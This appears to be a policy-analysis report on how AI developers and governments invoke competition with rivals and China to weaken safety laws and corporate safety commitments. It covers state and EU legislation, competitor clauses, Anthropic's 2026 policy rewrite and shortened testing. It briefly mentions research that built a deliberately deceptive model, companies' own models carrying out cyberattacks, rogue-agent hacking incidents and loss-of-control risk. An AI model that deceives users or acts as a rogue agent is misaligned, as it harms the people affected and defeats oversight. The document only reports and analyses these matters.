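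Lehane weakened this argument himself when he wrote that the European code already contained "requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". If so, a developer that had signed the code would have had little extra to do in California, and the state's rules could hardly have changed who led in AI. The remaining complaint is about duplicate paperwork, which the state could fix by accepting one document for both purposes. It would still need a way to act if the developer broke its European or federal promise.

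Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His main reasons, given in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), were that the federal government had no comprehensive AI policy and that the bill built on the experts' report. The act also includes a narrower version of what Lehane wanted, a compliance pathway for incident reports meant to avoid duplicating federal rules. Newsom said further alignment would be necessary if the federal government adopted standards at least as strong as California's.

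Newsom's office also used the talent argument in favor of regulation. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) cited California's 15.7% share of American AI job postings in 2024, against 8.8% for Texas, and presented the law as a way to keep the state ahead. It also repeated the figure from Newsom's veto, 32 companies out of 50. But these figures describe California before the law took effect, so they are not evidence of how the law affects talent.

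### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It required large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and barred them from releasing unsafe models. Fines started at $10 million and rose to $30 million for repeated violations.

Lobbyists for technology and AI companies argued that state laws should be uniform, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). That argument is easier to defend than a prediction that companies will leave, because following two sets of rules usually costs more than following one. But it doesn't show which state should change its law to match the other's.

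Some in the industry also spent money opposing one of the bill's two sponsors, Alex Bores. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported the bill, reported that Leading the Future was spending millions of dollars against him. The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back that political fund. The other sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, accused technology and venture capital companies of trying "to literally write their own AI safety laws". Campaign spending may change what legislators are willing to vote for, but it is not evidence of what a rule would cost.

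Governor Kathy Hochul offered to sign only if legislators replaced most of the text with California's. The two sides compromised, and she signed the act on December 19, 2025. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, compared with California's 15 days, and won a new oversight office. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models. Fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million after that.

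The compromise also based the law's coverage on a company's revenue instead of the cost of its computing. City & State notes that the original test would have covered developers in countries such as China, and that these developers generally have lower revenue. Narrowing the act therefore made one competitive complaint against it more accurate, since more foreign rivals now fall outside the law.

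In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), Berman and Oberfield, two lawyers at a New York firm, quote Hochul's explanation that the bill would have imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She also praised the final version for creating a "unified benchmark" with California. Neither reason depends on a rival overtaking New York or on researchers leaving. But Berman and Oberfield also write that pressure from technology companies and others led Hochul to temper the bill, and Axios reports that lobbyists negotiated changes to it. The industry group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), welcomed the result as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Bores also welcomed it, as proof that California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

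### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models and sets separate requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. In May 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the internal market, replied that there was no point in attempting blackmail. Within days, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

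The EU adopted the act in 2024, with duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed. In his 2025 letter to Newsom, Lehane boasted that OpenAI was the first American AI company to announce that it would sign the EU's code of practice. This shows that a developer can warn of leaving over a draft and later advertise its compliance with the law. It doesn't prove that Altman was bluffing, because the text changed after he spoke and his warning applied only if OpenAI found compliance impossible.

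In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause parts of the EU's AI Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. But in November, the Commission proposed delaying the act's duties for high-risk AI systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. It said the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.

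The Omnibus entered into force in July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The missing standards were a better reason for delay than the general competitiveness argument, because anyone could check whether the standards existed. They also justified only a later deadline, whereas the competitiveness argument has no obvious end date. Frontier developers gained less from the delay than companies that build or use high-risk systems, since these duties depend mainly on what a system is for.

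### Washington and the state laws

In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI wrote that the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It asked for federal relief from state AI laws in exchange for developers working voluntarily with the government on safety. A narrow lead makes small delays more important, which supports the second premise of the competitive argument, but it doesn't show that the state laws would cause such delays.

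That summer, Congress considered broader relief, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters said differing state rules would hold America back in competing with China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed it because it would have blocked state laws without providing a federal law to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. No single reason explains the vote, but Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who proposed the amendment to remove it, objected that it would leave children and artists without the protection of state laws.

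President Trump then acted without Congress. His December 11, 2025 order created the task force to challenge state laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. He said a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's objection concerns the president's power, so it doesn't depend on how harmful the patchwork is.

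A state can still weaken its law before any court rules on such a dispute. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to the public. The privacy center said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawsuits may have prompted the change, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

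In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A House draft then proposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. One of them was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own bill the White House had opposed. At the December panel that Keith covered, he said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" and announced that he would bring his bill back. By his reasoning, the rapid change that industry often cites as a reason not to legislate is also a reason not to forbid new legislation for years.

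### Open-weight models and the White House accord

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary program in which developers submit their most advanced models for government review. At a meeting on August 4, officials told leading American companies that the program would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the meeting. The exemption also covers American open-weight models, but it matters most for Chinese companies, which have released many of the strongest ones.

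The White House had not published the program's rules and gave no public reason for this exemption. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also said that regulation would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and be obsolete within 48 hours. A rule that named particular tests might well become outdated quickly. The objection applies less to California's law, because developers can update their own frameworks.

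The decision complicates the competitive argument. American developers say that safety rules bind them but not their Chinese rivals, yet their own government chose to exempt the rivals' models. Amodei had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Since the program was voluntary, a Chinese company could have refused to take part anyway, so the exemption probably reduced safety less than a gap in a binding law would have. But a developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model after releasing it, so testing beforehand is especially valuable.

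The White House accord followed on September 29, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the document, which is only 308 words long. Calls for stricter control had grown after cyberattacks by the companies' own models that summer. Trump responded by warning voters not to "kill the Golden Goose", and he has described unrestrained development as key to beating China. After the signing, he gave a different reason for leaving the matter to the companies, saying he was seeing "tremendous self-policing."

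Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the voluntary commitments developers made under President Biden included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, and that the new accord does not. Outsiders could test Trump's claim about self-policing by comparing what the companies do with what they promised, but the accord contains few specifics to compare against.

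The following week, investors at events in San Francisco praised the government's approach because, according to the Los Angeles Times, they expected it to raise profits for companies that build AI for defense and security. Those profits might help America compete with China, but investors would want them either way.

### How positions shifted in 2026

By this time the largest developers had begun to ask for binding rules. In June, Amodei wrote that Trump's order should go further and require tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. It had also favored federal action in 2024 and 2025, but as a substitute for state laws and with much more emphasis on voluntary cooperation.

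On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for federal legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarizes what each would require:

1. **Risk assessment:** developers would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. **Testing and auditing:** independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
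3. **Embedded evaluators:** outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of an employee.
4. **Speed limits:** a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
5. **Pacing:** companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants this law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also opposes weakening developers' existing liability for the harm they cause. OpenAI took the opposite position in 2025, when it asked Newsom to count a federal agreement as compliance with state law.

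Amodei still uses the competitive argument against a complete halt, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". For milder rules, he replies that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills on chip exports that Amodei supports for this purpose. According to Lau and colleagues, the latest version of one bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. If export controls can protect America's lead without relaxing a safety requirement, the fifth premise of the competitive argument fails. Whether they can depends on enforcement, and the administration has already accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced American chips.

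David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, saw the proposals as an attack on competitors. A Korean opinion article in OhmyNews, *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, quotes him as writing that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious". He claimed that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the law to apply from 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that this would burden start-ups that adapt open-weight models. If he is right about the lobbying, small companies have a fair complaint about the threshold, but Congress could raise it without abandoning the five principles.

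Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". The competitive argument is strongest against their proposal, because an American ban would not bind foreign developers.

Congress has not chosen between these positions. Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would add audits and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus that aims to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Industry groups still favor uniform rules. At the panel on December 1, Matt Schruers warned that some services might withdraw from states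 where compliance became too difficult.

| Case | Claim for relief | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Engineers and companies would leave; China would take the lead | Newsom vetoed the bill | It selected models by size and lacked a basis in evidence |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Inconsistent state rules would help Chinese companies | Newsom signed the bill | Washington had no comprehensive policy; the bill built on expert advice |
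| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | State laws should be uniform | Hochul signed a weaker version | The original was too broad and unspecific; the new text matched California's more closely |
| EU AI Act, 2023 draft | OpenAI would cease operating in the EU if it could not comply | The EU adopted a revised act in 2024 | The EU wanted safe, trustworthy AI under common rules |
| EU high-risk duties, 2025–26 | Unclear, overlapping rules would make Europe less competitive | The EU delayed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028 | Technical standards were not ready |
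| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | A patchwork would hold America back against China | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | No collective reason; Blackburn cited children and artists |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | A patchwork could stifle the industry | Trump ordered legal challenges and limits on funding | The same as the claim |
| Testing of open-weight models, August 2026 | Regulation would strangle innovation | The White House left them out of its voluntary program, according to unnamed sources | No public reason for the exemption |
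| White House accord, September 2026 | Unrestrained development is key to beating China | Six companies signed a voluntary accord | Trump said the companies were policing themselves |
| Federal legislation, late 2026 | Companies need one national standard | Congress has not decided | None yet |

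## When do developers relax their own safety commitments because of competitors?

A developer can relax its own safety commitments by using a competitor clause, rewriting its safety policy, or shortening a procedure that the policy never defined precisely. Clauses and rewrites appear in public documents, but the public usually learns of a shortened procedure only when staff talk to a reporter.

### How a competitor clause works

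The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most detailed clause. It covers the dangerous abilities that OpenAI tracks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. OpenAI may lower its safeguards against one of these dangers if the following happens:

1. Another frontier developer builds or releases a system with the dangerous ability and lacks comparable safeguards.
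2. OpenAI rigorously confirms this.
3. OpenAI judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
5. OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI does all the checking itself, and the clause doesn't require an outsider to confirm the finding. OpenAI would need to know how capable the rival's system is and how well the rival protects it, but companies keep much of this secret. The clause also doesn't specify who receives the supporting information or set a date for restoring the safeguards if the rival improves.

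The minimum set by the last step depends on how strong the rival's safeguards are. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 40. The last step would allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards until they stop only 41. Only the third step, a judgment about overall risk, might prevent OpenAI from going that low.

Anthropic's exception became wider over time. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, the exception applied if any other frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then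 be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. Anthropic could therefore act on a forecast about a rival, whereas OpenAI has to confirm something that has already happened.

Google DeepMind words this condition most loosely. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some safeguards have much less social value if other developers don't adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework "may depend" on whether others adopt similar protocols. It didn't specify how many others would have to refuse before it dropped any safeguards, or which ones it might drop.

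| Policy | What triggers relief | What the developer must disclose | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has the dangerous ability without comparable safeguards | The change, and support for the claim to be safer than the rival | Safer than the rival, with no meaningful rise in overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organizations don't adopt similar protocols | Nothing specific to the clause | None stated |
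| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The overall level of risk from AI, including its own | None stated |

All three companies signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, and a competitor clause is hard to reconcile with it. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce those risks. But signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and a developer could try to include a comparison with rivals. The developer would have to justify the criteria and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, so at least one official body could object.

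### Does a careless rival make safeguards pointless?

Competitor clauses assume that a developer's safeguards do less good when a rival has none. This is often true of misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will choose whichever capable model refuses least, so strict refusals by one company mostly send that person elsewhere. But this holds only while the rival's model is about as capable and still available. The stricter company's safeguards will matter again if the rival withdraws its model, though they may never regain their full value if anyone can download it.

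The assumption is much weaker for accidents and loss of control, because each developer's system adds its own chance of disaster. Suppose a careless rival has a 5% chance of losing control of its model and a careful developer has an independent 1% chance. The chance that at least one of them loses control is just under 6%. If the careful developer relaxes and its chance rises to 2%, the combined chance rises to almost 7%, so relaxing adds nearly as much risk as it would without the careless rival. A well-designed clause would therefore apply to misuse and exclude loss of control, but OpenAI's clause also covers AI systems that can improve themselves.

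Anthropic reasoned in 2024 that its own addition to the risk of catastrophe would be small. Jonathan Glover's example of a hundred bandits who each steal one bean from every plate also illustrates a problem with this reasoning. Five developers could each add a percentage point to the risk and truthfully call their own addition small, though together they would add about five points.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

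In 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy instead of using the policy's clause. Under the 2023 policy, it had promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to meet its own safety standards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Time magazine, which reviewed the new text, reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic also promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

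The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep a public roadmap of safety goals and issue regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. The stricter measures became recommendations for every developer.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. And a single company probably couldn't implement some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, without help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, added the competitive argument, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

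These reasons support different remedies. If a test can't show whether a model is dangerous, a developer could assume that it is. Anthropic did something close to this in 2025, when it applied stricter protections to a model before establishing that the model needed them. If a safeguard is impossible for one company to implement, it is reasonable to drop the requirement, but the old policy required a pause in that case. Only the competitive argument explains why Anthropic would go ahead without the safeguard. It is the strong form of the replacement argument, in which the careful developer stops and the least careful ones set the pace.

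The new condition also depends on what counts as a significant lead, which is hard to define. When Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to a training run in November, he said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a few months is too short to count, Anthropic's promise to delay will almost never apply, but if it is long enough, the promise may have bound Anthropic several times. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing in October that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic has therefore given up time to rivals since the rewrite, but its leaders decided how much and could have decided otherwise.

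Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Time he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm, which he called a "frog-boiling" effect. He approved of the emphasis on public reporting, but took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's lobbying, objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces this complaint and another, that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework". Calvin says this framework has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the framework they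 publish under the act, so if the weaker document is the one with legal force, a developer can loosen the stronger one without breaking the law.

Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions he said had cost Anthropic something, including strict filtering of biological questions, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agrees that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. The list is a fair answer to the claim that Anthropic never puts safety before revenue, but not to Calvin's point about commitments, because a company can make costly choices for years and still be free to stop.

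Some safety commitments depend on rivals from the start. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept". That criticism is too harsh if the aim is to start negotiations, since someone has to make the first offer. But as a safeguard, the pledge has no effect until every rival agrees, so any one company can block it by staying silent.

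### Relaxations without a clause

In April 2025 the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, by Cristina Criddle, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to assess new models, down from several months. Criddle spoke to eight people familiar with the process. Some testers had less than a week before the planned release of o3, a reasoning model. Her sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023 after about six months of testing, said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

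OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took weeks, but they only check for dangers that someone has already thought of. The GPT-4 tester was describing dangers that people find by experimenting. Comparing the results of short and long tests on the same model would help settle the question.

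OpenAI had not promised a minimum number of days of testing, so shorter testing did not necessarily break a commitment, and outsiders had no rule to cite when asking OpenAI to explain an exception. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, concerned a written rule whose meaning the two sides disputed.

Anthropic made a narrower change the following month. Its policy required stronger security, known as the ASL-3 standard, for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. The standard was meant to stop various kinds of thieves, including the company's own employees, from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective May 14, 2025, excluded "sophisticated insiders" from this group, meaning employees who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later,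 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, noticed the change and argued that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement. Anthropic considered the change minor. Greenblatt pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how large the exclusion was because they didn't know how many employees had such access. Anthropic's description was reasonable if the exclusion covered only a dozen people, but if it covered most engineers, the standard no longer protected against much of the insider threat.

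The timing suggests that Anthropic changed the standard because it could not have met the original by the release date. Competition would explain the change only if Anthropic chose that date in response to rivals, which nobody has shown. Greenblatt could criticize the change within days because Anthropic had published both versions of the policy, whereas Criddle needed eight sources to report the change in OpenAI's testing.

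### The argument for staying at the frontier

A developer that relaxes a safety commitment in order to keep up with rivals needs to explain why keeping up is good for anyone else. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Anthropic's answer in 2023, which the company had held since its early years: leading on safety requires building advanced models as well as studying them in theory. One of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, was then trying to make a version of Claude that deceived its users, to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. An experiment like that requires a capable model and the freedom to retrain it.

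Amodei also argues that a developer can influence other companies. He says the size of AI's risks depends on how people build it, and that this matters enormously because many developers can build it. In his "race to the top" strategy, a developer shows that a safe practice is possible, and market pressure then pushes others to copy it. Zvi relays an example from recruitment, in which Amodei asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

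The history of safety policies offers some support for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published frameworks within nine months of Anthropic's first one. But looser practices can spread the same way. Anthropic widened its competitor exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind had conditional wording by February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. This order doesn't prove copying, but a developer that claims credit for the spread of safety policies should consider whether it also helped spread the exceptions.

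The argument also supports being near the frontier much more strongly than it supports leading. Hubinger's experiment needed a good model, but the second-best one would have worked. Zvi similarly objects that a company can run the race to the top from second place or a tie for first, as Amodei himself concedes. Calvin attributes the opposite view to Anthropic, quoting its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If second place is good enough, a developer that is ahead can adopt a safeguard even if it loses the lead as a result, and only one that would fall far behind has a good reason to relax its commitments.

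On December 1, 2026, Shaya Zarkesh, who had led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team and left about three months earlier, published an open letter to his former colleagues. According to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), his central claim is that Anthropic's staff believe no other company will take the right precautions. He argues that this belief gives them "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead", which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety.

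According to Faisal, Zarkesh argues that this reasoning depends on fear of rivals, so the more Anthropic trusted its competitors, the weaker its safety reasons for speeding up would be. He says Anthropic first questioned whether it should do capabilities research at all, then accepted staying near the frontier without pushing it forward, and finally became comfortable working toward models that help to build their successors. He sees the removal of the pause commitments in version 3.0 as part of the same shift.

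If he is right about the incentive, it is a problem for competitor clauses too. These clauses let a developer relax its own safeguards if it judges that its rival's are not comparable. Even honest people will find that judgment easy to reach if they have spent years thinking of the rival as reckless, so it would help to have an outsider make it.

Zarkesh's remedy is to build trust, starting with direct talks between Amodei and Sam Altman. He praised OpenAI for its November 22 release of closely guarded data about its models' training and a proposal for safety measurements that companies could share, which he called "a true olive branch". According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, he thought Amodei's November essay was dismissive to give this disclosure a single sentence, and he argued that a company can't easily lead by example once it has alienated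 the people it hopes to influence. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports the same doubt about whether Anthropic's standards affect other companies without cooperation.

The shared measurements may be more useful than the conversations. Trust between two chief executives could disappear when one of them leaves or a product launch goes badly, but common measurements would let each company check the other's safeguards without relying on that trust. Zarkesh also accepts that Anthropic has historical reasons to distrust OpenAI, where its founders used to work, and he credits Anthropic for its research and its work on regulation. His account is good evidence of how people inside the company reason, but weaker evidence that Anthropic sped up the race, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without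 it.

Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to Business Insider, but Amodei's essay, published a day earlier, partly answers it. He wrote that stopping development is "both infeasible and undesirable" but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition concerns AI in general, so it doesn't help decide whether Anthropic should relax a particular safeguard to keep up with a rival.

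The argument also requires the careful developer to be clearly more careful than the one that would replace it. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) quotes his judgment that "Neither company is acting responsibly." One person's judgment doesn't establish that the two are equally careless. But the smaller the difference in care between them, the less the public gains when the more careful one relaxes a safeguard to stay ahead.

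### Published conditions and private exceptions

A competitor clause is better than a private decision to make an exception because it gives outsiders a condition to check. If OpenAI used its clause, they could ask which rival it meant, look at that rival's published safeguards and dispute the comparison. They might find that the rival had never released the model, or that OpenAI's safeguards had fallen below the minimum its clause allows. When managers shorten a test for one launch, there is no such condition. A clause as vague as Google DeepMind's is only slightly better, since almost any difference between companies would satisfy it.

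The drawback is that when one company uses its clause, others can more easily use theirs. Suppose developers A, B and C have safeguards that score 90, 85 and 40 out of 100. C has no clause and a modest share of the market. B points to C and lowers its safeguards to 45. A might have struggled to argue that C alone made A's safeguards pointless, but now that B, a major competitor, is at 45, A can lower its own to 46. Both have followed a rule to stay safer than the rival they cite. If C later improves to 60, nothing obliges A or B to raise their scores again. If they don't, C has the best safeguards and a reason to adopt its own clause.

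This resembles the earlier race model, in which teams cut precautions in response to one another, but here each cut has a published justification. Several changes to the clauses would limit the decline in safeguards. A fixed minimum would stop it at a known level whatever rivals did. A rule against citing a rival that has itself used a competitor clause would stop the chain at B. An expiry date would require A and B to make their case again once C had improved, and an outside evaluator could check the comparison before a developer relaxed its safeguards.

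## How much would safety requirements slow a developer, and would it lose its lead?

A developer that cites its rivals as a reason for an exemption is claiming that a safety requirement would delay it enough to change who leads. This is the second premise of the competitive argument, and checking it means comparing the number of days the requirement would add with the number of days the developer is ahead. Both figures are uncertain, but some requirements cause so little delay that the uncertainty hardly matters.

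### What testing and reporting cost

In late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety testing would add about a thousandth to the cost of training GPT-6. He was considering SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill, which he summarized as requiring companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test models for abilities that could cause mass casualties, and tell the government about dangerous results. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run such tests on public models, and he guessed that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, since it pays higher salaries, and expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train.

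Alexander then asked some people at AI companies whether this seemed right. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He thought the next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

The figure of a thousandth depends heavily on the cost of training. $25 million is a three-thousandth of a $75 billion training run, but 2.5% of a $1 billion run. A fixed cost is therefore a larger burden for a company with smaller runs, which is a good reason for SB 53 to reserve its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The 1% figure comes from informal conversations with unnamed people, so nobody can check how they arrived at it.

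Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice requires developers to publish their compliance costs, so outsiders have to estimate them from substitutes such as the budgets of nonprofits. SB 53 prescribes no particular test or waiting period, so most of its cost is staff time spent on documents and reports. But the EU's code can delay a model, because signatories promise not to go ahead if they find the risk unacceptable. A developer that follows both can reuse much of the work, if Chris Lehane of OpenAI was right that the code resembles what California was considering.

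Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of Alexander's points but disputes his arithmetic. Adding up the testers' salaries works only if their work is separate from everyone else's, and the post argues that this isn't true of any organization. New procedures create "coordination friction", which slows the whole company's experiments. For example, about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in the legal department, but the post says they slow the business by far more than 2.5%.

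The blog doesn't measure that slowdown, and it concedes that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough trouble to be worth it. Alexander's tenfold increase was also meant to account for slowdowns of this kind. The blog and Alexander therefore disagree about whether ten is a large enough multiplier, and a measured case from another field suggests that ten is sometimes too small.

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened control of dangerous pathogens by requiring laboratories to register and researchers to pass background checks. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) compared the number of scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. The field grew, with more papers and more authors each year, but the American research funding spent per paper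 rose roughly two- to fivefold.

The rules probably didn't cause all of that increase, though their indirect costs were enormous if they did. Funding for biodefense rose steeply in the same years, and a sudden increase in money usually buys less per dollar. Some of the money also paid for secure laboratories that would produce papers only later. The pathogen rules were more intrusive than SB 53, since they governed who could handle which samples from day to day. The study is therefore more relevant to a rule requiring clearance for every AI researcher than to one requiring a company to publish a safety framework.

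### What developers gave up in 2026

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in disrupted its work much more than writing reports would. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In its research clusters, the company also stopped all work in which frontier models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, then assessed each workload before letting it resume. In mid-August, many workloads for Astra, its next flagship model, were still waiting for more secure systems.

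Heath (2026) wrote in Time magazine's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had "shifted resources towards safety". Those resources included staff. Greg Brockman said OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quoted Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, as saying the company would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development".

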